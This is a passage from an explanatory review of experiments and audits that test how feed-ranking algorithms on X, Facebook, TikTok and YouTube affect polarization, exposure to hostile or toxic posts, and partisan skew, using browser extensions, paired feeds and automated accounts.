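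Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid put more weight on the loss of news, which she thinks leaves a gap for more radical voices to fill. She and Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra both warned against assuming the same effect in other countries. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo saw no proof of mass manipulation, but argued that small shifts on X could still matter because journalists and politicians use it heavily and carry its debates into other media. The experiment did not test this, since it surveyed only X users.

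All of these readings concern X as it was in mid-2023. The company has since rebuilt its ranking system, and it could have changed the algorithm during the seven-week experiment without the researchers knowing.

### How a browser extension reorders a feed

An experiment that uses X's own settings can compare only the feeds X offers, but a browser extension lets researchers test other rankings. When someone opens a social media site, the browser requests a batch of posts from the platform. The extension intercepts the reply and sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The browser then displays the result as if it had come from the platform. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, presents it as a way to run field experiments without the platform's cooperation.

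The method works only on computers, because phone apps don't run browser extensions. Researchers can move or hide posts the platform has already selected, but they can't search all of its posts for others. To add posts, they need a separate source.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. They reported the study in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up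 about a tenth of participants' feeds before the intervention.

The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, the extension altered the feeds of the treatment groups in one of two ways:

- In the reduced-exposure experiment (727 people), it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. Participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
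- In the increased-exposure experiment (529 people), it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's own politics. Participants saw 23% more of them than the control group.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Reduced exposure made the ratings 2.1 degrees warmer, and increased exposure made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness with reduced exposure and more with increased exposure, but these differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

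The two effects are almost equal, although the feeds changed by very different amounts. If a tenth of posts are hostile, cutting them by 91% removes about nine posts in every hundred, while raising them by 23% adds only two or three. The inserted posts may each have had more influence because they took the user's side, or because the extension placed them where people would see them. The similarity could also be due to chance. The intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for reduced exposure and from 0.17 to 4.79 for increased exposure, so the true effects could differ widely.

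Participants could not easily tell what had changed, which is an advantage over the experiment with X's own tabs. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Users could still find the demoted posts by scrolling, but the 91% drop shows that few did.

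Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and expect any real effect to be small, but their data on reposts are too limited to support that expectation. In the increased-exposure experiment, people reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but if it were real, it would mean that increased exposure roughly doubled the repost rate, which a platform would be unlikely to consider a small effect.

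The participants were also unusual. Only people whose feeds were at least 5% political could join, which excluded about a quarter of those screened, and two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. The last survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker caution that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not hold for X today. They value the method because researchers can repeat it as platforms change.

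### A longer test with five rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, and kept the extension running for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two of the alternatives ranked constructive posts higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

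Taken together, the five alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The ranking that demoted insults and the one that added news each had a significant effect separately, but the data were not sufficient to show that these two worked better than the other three.

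The researchers compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. The measures differ slightly, because the earlier one covers only feelings towards the other party. Both experiments found small reductions, despite using different rankings and running for very different lengths of time. The Meta experiments found none, but they tested cruder changes, such as chronological order and fewer reshares, which don't distinguish hostile political posts from civil ones.

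Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than 30 seconds a day, and time on X rose by about 20 seconds. People also reported slightly worse experiences. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the reason may be that the team had not tested the rankings on users first, or that more news about the other party is depressing.

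### Hiding toxic posts

An extension can also hide posts altogether. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used one to study whether platforms profit from toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) posts. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 people used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with the extension installed. For a randomly chosen group of them, it hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would consider toxic. One of the researchers described the results in ProMarket.

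Hiding toxic posts reduced an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where people spent about 9% less time each day and saw fewer advertisements. Some of that time went to other platforms, such as Reddit. So a company that ranks for engagement has a financial reason to keep toxic posts in its feeds, even if its users dislike them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments. But some of these posts made them worse off, judging by how much money they wanted for reading similar ones again.

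In a later experiment, hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, again for six weeks. One control group lost a similar share of posts chosen at random and showed no such effect, so a shorter or disrupted feed alone does not explain the increase. Loneliness also increased, and symptoms worsened more for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. The researchers suggest that people can learn what those around them care about even from an angry post.

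### One ranking change or the whole algorithm

In the experiments with browser extensions, the control group sees the platform's ordinary ranked feed, and the treatment group sees the same feed with one extra rule applied. Comparing the groups shows the effect of that rule, because the platform's algorithm ranks both feeds. The results can't show how polarized or engaged people would be without the platform's ranking.

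Estimating the effect of X's algorithm on polarization from Piccardi and colleagues' result also requires knowing how much hostility the algorithm adds. If 8% of posts in a chronological feed were hostile, compared with about 10.6% in the ranked one, ranking would add roughly as much hostility as the increased-exposure treatment did, and might cool feelings by a similar amount. If the chronological figure were 12%, ranking would be reducing hostility. Piccardi and colleagues did not record chronological feeds. They think X probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement might increase political posts in general without favouring hostile ones.

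Because Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole algorithm, they can't say which part of it changed people's opinions. Their participants got more conservative posts, more posts from activists, more entertainment and much less news all at once. They found no effect on affective polarization, which is compatible with the results of Piccardi and colleagues if the switch changed the amount of hostility only slightly, or if other changes offset it. A browser extension could separate these possibilities, for example by restoring the missing news to a ranked feed without changing anything else.

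Both kinds of experiment change the feeds of a few thousand people at most, so they can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more, partly because less polarized users share less polarizing material. The first toxicity experiment gives this some support, because people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic. People who post would also adapt to the new ranking, as Clementson argues they have adapted to the current one. Some might become more constructive, while others might only learn which phrases get a good score from the classifier.

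## Comparing a ranked and a chronological feed for the same user

Researchers can record a ranked and a chronological feed for the same person at nearly the same moment. The person's tastes, the accounts they follow and the day's news are then the same for both feeds, so any difference comes from how the platform selects and orders posts. By contrast, an experiment that gives some people a ranked feed and others a chronological one compares different people.

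Comparing both feeds for the same user makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose politics fills 5% of one user's chronological feed and 60% of another's, and ranking adds 3 percentage points to each. If the study instead compared one group's ranked feeds with another group's chronological feeds, the large differences between users could easily hide those 3 points. Comparing each user's two feeds shows the 3-point increase for every user, so a few hundred volunteers can be enough.

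The design can't remove the influence of past ranking on whom people follow and what authors post, so it shows only what ranking adds today for someone with that history. Because nobody switches feeds, it also can't show how people would behave after a few months with a chronological feed.

The method comes from crowdsourced audits of Twitter, in which volunteers let researchers record what the platform showed them. This is a form of data donation, where users give researchers a copy of data from their own accounts. Gauthier and colleagues also saved both feeds from some participants in their experiment on X.

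### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected 1,730 pairs of ranked and chronological feeds from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants could take part up to four times in 17 days. A Chrome extension copied the top of each participant's ranked feed behind an overlay that hid the tweets, while the researchers queried Twitter directly for the newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, shown in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

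Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author of each tweet seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which side it favoured, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed their feelings about either side. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets separately, and its labels showed a similar pattern.

Ranking increased expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations, sadness and anxiety by a little over 0.2 each, and hostility to the other political side by 0.24. It had no significant effect on expressed happiness. These effects are in standard deviations of participants' averages for their chronological feeds, so an effect of 1 would equal the typical distance between one person's feed and the average feed. The change looks smaller in the raw ratings because most tweets in either feed expressed little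 or no anger. Average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

The differences are easier to picture among political tweets alone, for which an earlier version of the paper gives percentages.

| Political tweets | Share in chronological feed | Share in ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% | +19% | 10 points |
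| Hostile to the other side | 38% | 46% | +21% | 8 points |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% | +4% | 2 points |
| From the opposing side | 11% | 16% | +45% | 5 points |

As the last two rows show, Twitter's ranking gave people more posts from their opponents, and many of the posts it added were angry. This contradicts the popular idea that ranking keeps people in a "filter bubble" of agreement.

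Among all tweets, political or not, the hostile share rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or about three more in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues added a similar number of hostile posts to people's feeds in their increased-exposure experiment, which lowered warmth towards the other party by 2.5 degrees. Ranking could plausibly have a similar effect, but the comparison is loose because Piccardi and colleagues used a stricter definition of hostility, studied X a year and a half later, and added only posts that took the user's side.

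Participants felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the ranked feed (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). But they gave these ratings immediately after each tweet, and the feelings may have faded within minutes. The chronological feed experiment at Meta found no effect on affective polarization over three months.

### Ranking by what users say they want

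A ranked feed can be angrier than the chronological one and still be what its user wants. Someone who follows a columnist may enjoy the furious tweets and skip the polite ones, but can tell Twitter this only by engaging. To separate deliberate choice from reflex, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Their answers are stated preferences, while a platform infers preferences from engagement.

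With "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, tweets averaged 0.53 in the ranked feed and 0.51 in the chronological feed. Political tweets averaged slightly lower in the ranked feed (0.47) than in the chronological one (0.52). All four averages are well above zero, so people said yes far more often than no, even to political tweets in the ranked feed. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so one might have expected them to like the ranked tweets much better than the chronological ones.

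Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They pooled the tweets from each participant's two feeds, just under 20 per participant, and kept the ten that the participant rated highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

The simulated feed showed participants fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side than Twitter's feed did, but about as much hostility towards the other side. A platform that ranked this way might make feeds more pleasant by showing people more of what they already agree with. The simulated feed also did no better than Twitter's in how its tweets made people feel about the two sides.

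Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial and religious groups. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the bias.

This drawback may depend on how the feed breaks ties. The average answer was about 0.5, so at least half of the tweets must have received a "yes", which is nearly enough to fill a feed of ten. For many participants, the choice among equally wanted tweets would then have been largely random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show people more from their own side. A platform could also choose from thousands of posts, including civil ones by political opponents, whereas Twitter's engagement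 ranking had already selected about half of the study's small pool.

A working system would need many more answers than users normally give. Platforms already ask some users whether a post interested them, and train models to predict the answers for everyone else. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention. But platforms still give the surveys little weight compared with engagement, which is more closely tied to advertising revenue.

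### Which accounts gained an audience

Efstratiou and colleagues reused these feeds to study accounts instead of tweets. Besides the gains for Elon Musk and right-leaning accounts described earlier, they found a change in which accounts reached the most people.

In the chronological feeds of the 376 participants matched by politics, the ten accounts that reached the most people included the New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN, the Washington Post, the BBC and Fox News. None of these six was in the top ten for ranked feeds, which instead included commentators and entertainment accounts such as Jack Posobiec, the Hodgetwins and Barstool Sports. The Associated Press lost 40 of the 52 participants it had reached in the chronological feeds.

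News outlets post often, which helps them in a chronological feed, and they usually link to their own sites. Tweets in the ranked feed contained, on average, about a quarter as many links as tweets in the chronological feed. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that linked more lost more of their audience. They suggest that Twitter may have wanted to keep users from leaving, but their data can't show the motive.

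They also compared the accounts in each ranked feed with the accounts the participant followed, so the baseline in this table is the follow list, not the chronological feed.

| Participants | Right-leaning share of followed accounts | Right-leaning share of accounts in ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7.0% | 14.3% | +105% | 7 points |
| Independents | 22.0% | 28.8% | +31% | 7 points |
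| Republicans | 50.2% | 56.5% | +13% | 6 points |

The ratio for Democrats is eight times the ratio for Republicans, but the lifts are almost equal. Twitter could have produced this pattern without treating Democrats differently. If it added the same number of right-leaning accounts to every feed, the ratio would be highest for Democrats, because they had chosen to follow so few.

These findings describe what users saw better than they explain why. The factors that Efstratiou and colleagues measured, such as agitating tweets and Musk's attention, account for only about a quarter of the variation in how much accounts gained or lost.

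### Users' values and the posts X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with what people care about in general. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers used quotas to match the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

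The researchers used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes tradition, personal security, caring for others and protecting nature. They surveyed participants about their own values. To identify the values expressed in posts, they trained a language model on people's ratings, adjusting for the raters' frequent disagreements.

They then looked only at posts from accounts the user followed, leaving out those X added from other accounts, and estimated how the values expressed in a post were related to its chance of getting into the ranked feed. X was more likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and less likely to promote posts about caring for people, being dependable or protecting nature.

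Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare these results with users' values. The correlation is +1 if a person's values come in the same order as the values in the feed, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
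| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. X's selection from those posts ran slightly against users' values, averaging −0.15, and more so for Democrats. In a second study, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The gap between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that X's ranking conflicts with everyone's values. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers wrote that the content X amplified was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That comparison cannot apply to the second study, which found no misalignment for Republicans.

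One possible explanation for the gap is that X promoted the same kinds of posts to everybody. The estimates of what X promoted appear to be averages across the sample, which the researchers compared with each person's own values. If X promoted posts about tradition and security, which Republicans value more, Democrats would get a lower figure even if the algorithm used no information about them individually. This would resemble the earlier Twitter data, where nearly equal additions of right-leaning accounts changed Democrats' feeds most. However, Morosini and colleagues, using artificial accounts, found that X's ranked feed amplified toxic posts for left-leaning accounts but not for right-leaning ones.

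People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. A user who ranks tradition near the bottom of their values can still enjoy a friend's post about a family Christmas, even though it would count as misaligned. So Epstein and colleagues' result is compatible with the slightly higher ratings that participants in the 2023 study gave to tweets from the ranked feed.

### Replies as the suspected cause

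Epstein and colleagues think replies explain why X promotes posts that conflict with users' values. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post about border security, X may predict that they will reply to similar posts and show them more of those, which leads to more arguments.

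The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours after collecting the feeds, and had 961 usable actions from 149 people. Only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The replies also came after the feeds they are supposed to explain, so the argument depends on people having replied in much the same way before. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment and more data.

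The table above shows that users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, and likes and reposts made up most of the engagement. Stanford HAI's account of the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), instead reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Posts with many likes, reposts and replies across all users tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, which suggests another cause. X could have promoted these values because they were popular on the platform, regardless of what Democrats argued about. Both causes could operate together, and the data can't separate them.

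### X's answer and how to check it

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, by then the company's former head of product, posted a reply in August 2026. Bier agreed that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), but said this was no longer true. Bier said that in July X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 if the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold.

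The admission supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation, since it comes from someone who had access to X's internal data. The claimed improvement is harder to assess, because the statement quoted by 404 Media gives no figures and doesn't define ragebait. The improvement may also concern different posts, since Epstein and colleagues studied only posts from followed accounts, while much of the ragebait Bier had in mind may have come from strangers. News reports from July don't settle the matter either. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) describes a change to which replies appear first under a post, not to the ranking of the main feed.

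X's published code offers a partial check. In Mick's reading from December 2026, a predicted reply between accounts that follow each other counts 20 and a like 0.708. If the 20 includes the fifteenfold boost, an ordinary reply would count about 1.3, or roughly two likes, compared with up to 27 likes in 2023. Mick also found a new rule that makes X ignore predicted replies for posts it has labelled as fishing for them, but one of the switches that control the rule isn't in the public code. Even complete code would show only the weights, not the posts users saw as a result.

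X could settle the question by keeping a random group of users on the old reply weights and publishing how much ragebait each group saw. Outsiders could collect both feeds again from a similar sample and see whether the correlation for Democrats had moved towards zero. But X has changed many other things since 2024, so they couldn't attribute any improvement to the reply weights alone. A panel of volunteers whose extensions record both feeds every week would be more useful, because researchers could look for a sudden shift on the date of a change.

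Researchers could test the feedback loop by asking a random half of such a panel not to reply to posts they disagree with. If Epstein and colleagues are right, those volunteers' ranked feeds should match their stated values more closely within weeks, while the other half's should not. Under weights like those Bier describes, the difference between the two halves should be much smaller than it would have been in 2024.

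Some of the same researchers helped develop a way to sort a feed directly by the values a user chooses, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). According to the article in Stuff, people could tell quite well whether a sample feed matched their values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", a risk similar to the one in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed.

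### Who donates a feed

Volunteers who let researchers record their feeds differ from other users. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. The participants were online workers who earned $10 for about half an hour. Of those who agreed to take part, 18% did not complete the data collection, because they chose not to use the extension or it failed.

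The skew matters less here than in a survey of opinions, because researchers compare each volunteer's ranked feed with the same person's chronological feed. But if ranking affects older people's feeds differently, an average taken mostly from young people will be wrong for Twitter as a whole. Researchers can check whether the effect varies with traits they have measured. Milli and colleagues, for example, found that ranking made both left- and right-leaning users feel worse about the other side. Quotas like those Epstein and colleagues used can balance a sample by party or gender, but they can't bring in people who won't let researchers' software read their feeds.

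Browser extensions also miss what people do in phone apps. This has little effect on the data about which posts people see if X ranks posts the same way on phones and computers, but outsiders can't easily verify that. It matters more for engagement. Epstein and colleagues recorded posts viewed by 1,023 people but had usable likes, reposts and replies from only 149, and some of the others may have engaged with posts on their phones instead.

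The samples cover short periods and only the top of the feed. According to the crowdsourced audit of Twitter, users looked at about 30 tweets per session, three times as many as Milli and colleagues asked about in each feed. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they used only the first five tweets, which suggests that the exact number isn't critical but is weak evidence about tweets as far down as the thirtieth. Answering a series of questions about a tweet also makes people consider it more carefully than they would while scrolling.

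In February 2023, while the feeds were being collected, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The feeds all date from the same 17 days, so they can't show whether the unusually large gain for Musk's account was temporary.

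## Audits with automated accounts

Researchers can't change volunteers' tastes, follow lists or histories, but they can control these traits in accounts they create, called sock-puppet accounts, and record what the platform shows each one. Two accounts can be identical except for the party they seem to support, so a consistent difference between their feeds must be the platform's response to that apparent support. Researchers can also imitate people who rarely volunteer, such as heavy viewers of far-right videos. Efstratiou and colleagues trace much of the interest in this method to a 2020 study that followed YouTube's recommendations towards videos from the alt-right, a far-right movement.

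Platforms personalize feeds partly based on what users do, so researchers must decide how an automated account should behave. It can simply read the feed, watch every video for the same length of time, copy a real person's viewing, or let a language model choose what to like.

### Accounts that only read

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X between 2 October and 19 November 2024, around the American presidential election. The accounts never liked, reposted or replied to anything, so X had to personalize their feeds from their follow lists and profiles. The researchers set up four groups of 30:

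- Left-leaning accounts followed ten left-of-centre news outlets, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, and the House and Senate Democrats.
- Right-leaning accounts followed ten right-of-centre outlets and the Republican equivalents.
- Balanced accounts followed outlets slightly to the left and right of centre, and both parties' candidates.
- Neutral accounts followed nobody, like a newly registered user.

Software saved each account's ranked feed four times a day, collecting 9.79 million tweets. Ye and colleagues studied only tweets from authors the account didn't follow. These made up 56% to 62% of the feed in the three groups that followed anyone. The researchers used the balanced accounts as the baseline because a chronological feed can't serve as one for such tweets.

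For each author, they counted appearances per 1,000 tweets and gave less weight to tweets further down the feed. They assumed that the top fifth of a feed gets 70% of a reader's attention. They based this figure on how views are spread among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which may have little to do with how far people scroll on X. They then calculated:

Amplification ratio = ((exposure in partisan accounts + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced accounts + 1) − 1) × 100%

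Adding 1 avoids division by zero, but it shrinks the ratio for authors who rarely appear. An author with a weighted count of one in balanced feeds and two in left-leaning feeds gets +50% instead of +100%.

X showed left-leaning accounts more left-leaning authors and fewer right-leaning ones than it showed balanced accounts, and did the reverse for right-leaning accounts. The most favoured authors on each side gained more than 50% in exposure. Elon Musk was among the authors whose exposure fell most in left-leaning feeds compared with balanced ones. This doesn't mean that X hid his posts from Democrats, because the balanced accounts also had ranked feeds, and X could have promoted Musk heavily to everyone but slightly less to left-leaning accounts.

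The neutral accounts received posts from more right-leaning than left-leaning authors. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning authors had 12.9%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%. Ye and colleagues call this a default right-leaning bias, which implies an equal split as the baseline. X might not have produced an equal split under any ranking. If right-leaning authors posted more or were more popular on X that autumn, a plain list of the most popular tweets would also have leaned right. Whatever the cause, a new user would have seen more from the right before expressing any preference. The balanced accounts received a roughly even mix, so following a handful of accounts was enough to change the mix a user saw.

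Researchers can construct a chronological baseline if they include tweets from followed accounts. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 passive accounts during the American midterm elections of November 2022. Each account started by following one Senate candidate, then followed more accounts every day, either ones that its existing follows had retweeted or ones that Twitter suggested. Twice a day, the researchers saved the first 50 tweets from both the ranked and the chronological feed.

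The researchers scored authors from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Ranking moved the average score about 0.12 to the right, while following right-leaning accounts instead of left-leaning ones moved it 1.54, about 13 times as far.

Their results on unreliable news depend heavily on what is counted. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one link to an unreliable site in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of ranked ones. However, ranking removed most links of every kind, cutting the total these accounts saw from 2,394 to 270. As a share of all links, unreliable ones hardly changed for right-leaning accounts (31.5% in the chronological feed and 29.3% in the ranked one) and rose from 3.8% to 9% for left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one tweet about a false or unsupported election rumour, with or without a link, in 14.2% of chronological sessions and 28.3% of ranked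 ones.

### Accounts that watch partisan videos first

On TikTok, where follow lists matter little, researchers have to signal an account's preferences by watching videos. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, set up 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, with phones set to locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. In a first step called seeding, most accounts watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels that supported one party. The researchers had matched each Democratic channel with a Republican one that had similar numbers of followers and likes.

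For the next six days, each account watched up to ten seconds of each video TikTok recommended, regardless of content. Political recommendations jumped after seeding and then declined, but stayed well above the level for neutral accounts, which had watched no partisan videos. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced enough data, with more than 280,000 recommendations in total.

Three language models classified the videos by majority vote, using transcripts. Only about a quarter of the recommendations had a transcript, so the main analysis leaves out most of what the accounts saw. Students checked a sample of the remaining videos by hand and found fewer political ones but a similar balance between the parties.

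TikTok's feed has no chronological version, so the researchers compared Republican-seeded accounts with Democratic-seeded ones. Each account's score was the share of its political videos that favoured Republicans or attacked Democrats, minus the share that did the opposite. If TikTok treated the parties symmetrically and Republican-seeded accounts scored +0.6, Democratic-seeded ones would score −0.6. The "skew" is the departure from this symmetry. Scores of +0.6 and −0.4 would give a Republican skew of 0.2, which is about what the researchers found.

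They report that Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own party than Democratic-seeded accounts did, and that Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content aligned with the other party. These figures appear to be percentage points, because they add up to 19 points, or 0.19, which is almost exactly the skew.

Most of the difference in opposing content came from videos attacking the party an account was seeded to favor. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic-seeded accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican-seeded accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare in both groups (2.9% and 2.3%, respectively). Democratic-seeded accounts saw opposing videos mostly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican-seeded accounts saw opposing videos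 mostly about abortion.

The skew shows that TikTok responded differently to two kinds of account that had behaved in nearly the same way. It doesn't measure amplification, because it doesn't show whether either group saw more partisan content than it would have under another ranking.

### Whether engagement explains the skew

TikTok could produce such a skew without favouring a party, by promoting whatever gets a response. Biswas, Sabet and Lin found that toxic and partisan videos attracted more engagement in a sample of 51,680 political TikTok videos from the same election (*Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, 2025). If Republican videos attracted more engagement than Democratic ones, ranking by engagement would spread them further.

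Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with dozens of simple models. Each model drew videos at random from those the accounts had already seen, but favoured videos that scored higher on measures such as likes or the channel's follower count. All the models produced a much smaller skew than the real one, and many leaned Democratic. On the combined engagement measure that most favoured Republican videos, their advantage would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the real skew.

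These tests make public engagement totals an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish the cause. TikTok can also use private data, especially on how long people watch. If real Democrats tend to watch attacks on their party to the end, even in anger, TikTok may have learned to show such videos to accounts that resemble Democrats. The researchers looked for a related pattern in comments and found no sign that Democrats commented more on Republican videos than Republicans did on Democratic ones, but most viewers don't comment.

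The seed channels may also have contributed to the skew. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, whereas the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. People who watch politicians' official channels may have different tastes from people who watch independent commentators, and TikTok could have responded to this difference instead of to party. Repeating the experiment with only independent creators on both sides would test this. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't determine whether the skew comes from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

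They also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. But the survey asked about changes since March 2024, a period that included Trump's election victory. News about the winner would probably have increased pro-Trump content under almost any ranking.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

An account that accepts every recommendation can show that a platform recommends partisan videos, but not whether a real viewer would have watched fewer of them without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by starting from the histories of real viewers.

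The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from the measurement company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. In 93 of these, far-right channels played a large part in the person's news viewing, although only about 1% of all the histories were of this type.

In early 2023, four automated accounts, or bots, watched the first 60 videos from each history on YouTube. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules. One always played the top "up next" video, another picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the results:

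Effect of recommendations = partisanship of videos the rule-following bot watched − partisanship of videos the copying bot watched

Suppose the copying bot's videos average 0.15 on the partisanship scale. If the "up next" bot also averages 0.15, its recommendations are partisan, but no more so than the videos the person chose. Researchers running an ordinary audit would have only the "up next" bot and might attribute all of the 0.15 to YouTube. If the "up next" bot averages 0.05, the effect is −0.10, and relying on recommendations has made the viewing more moderate.

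All three rules led to less partisan viewing than the real histories. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. The homepage had the strongest moderating effect. The rule-following bots did not drift towards more partisan videos as they watched more. A separate experiment on heavy viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

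The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's tastes change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had started with 30 or 120. They took longer to fade from the homepage, especially for bots that had started with 120.

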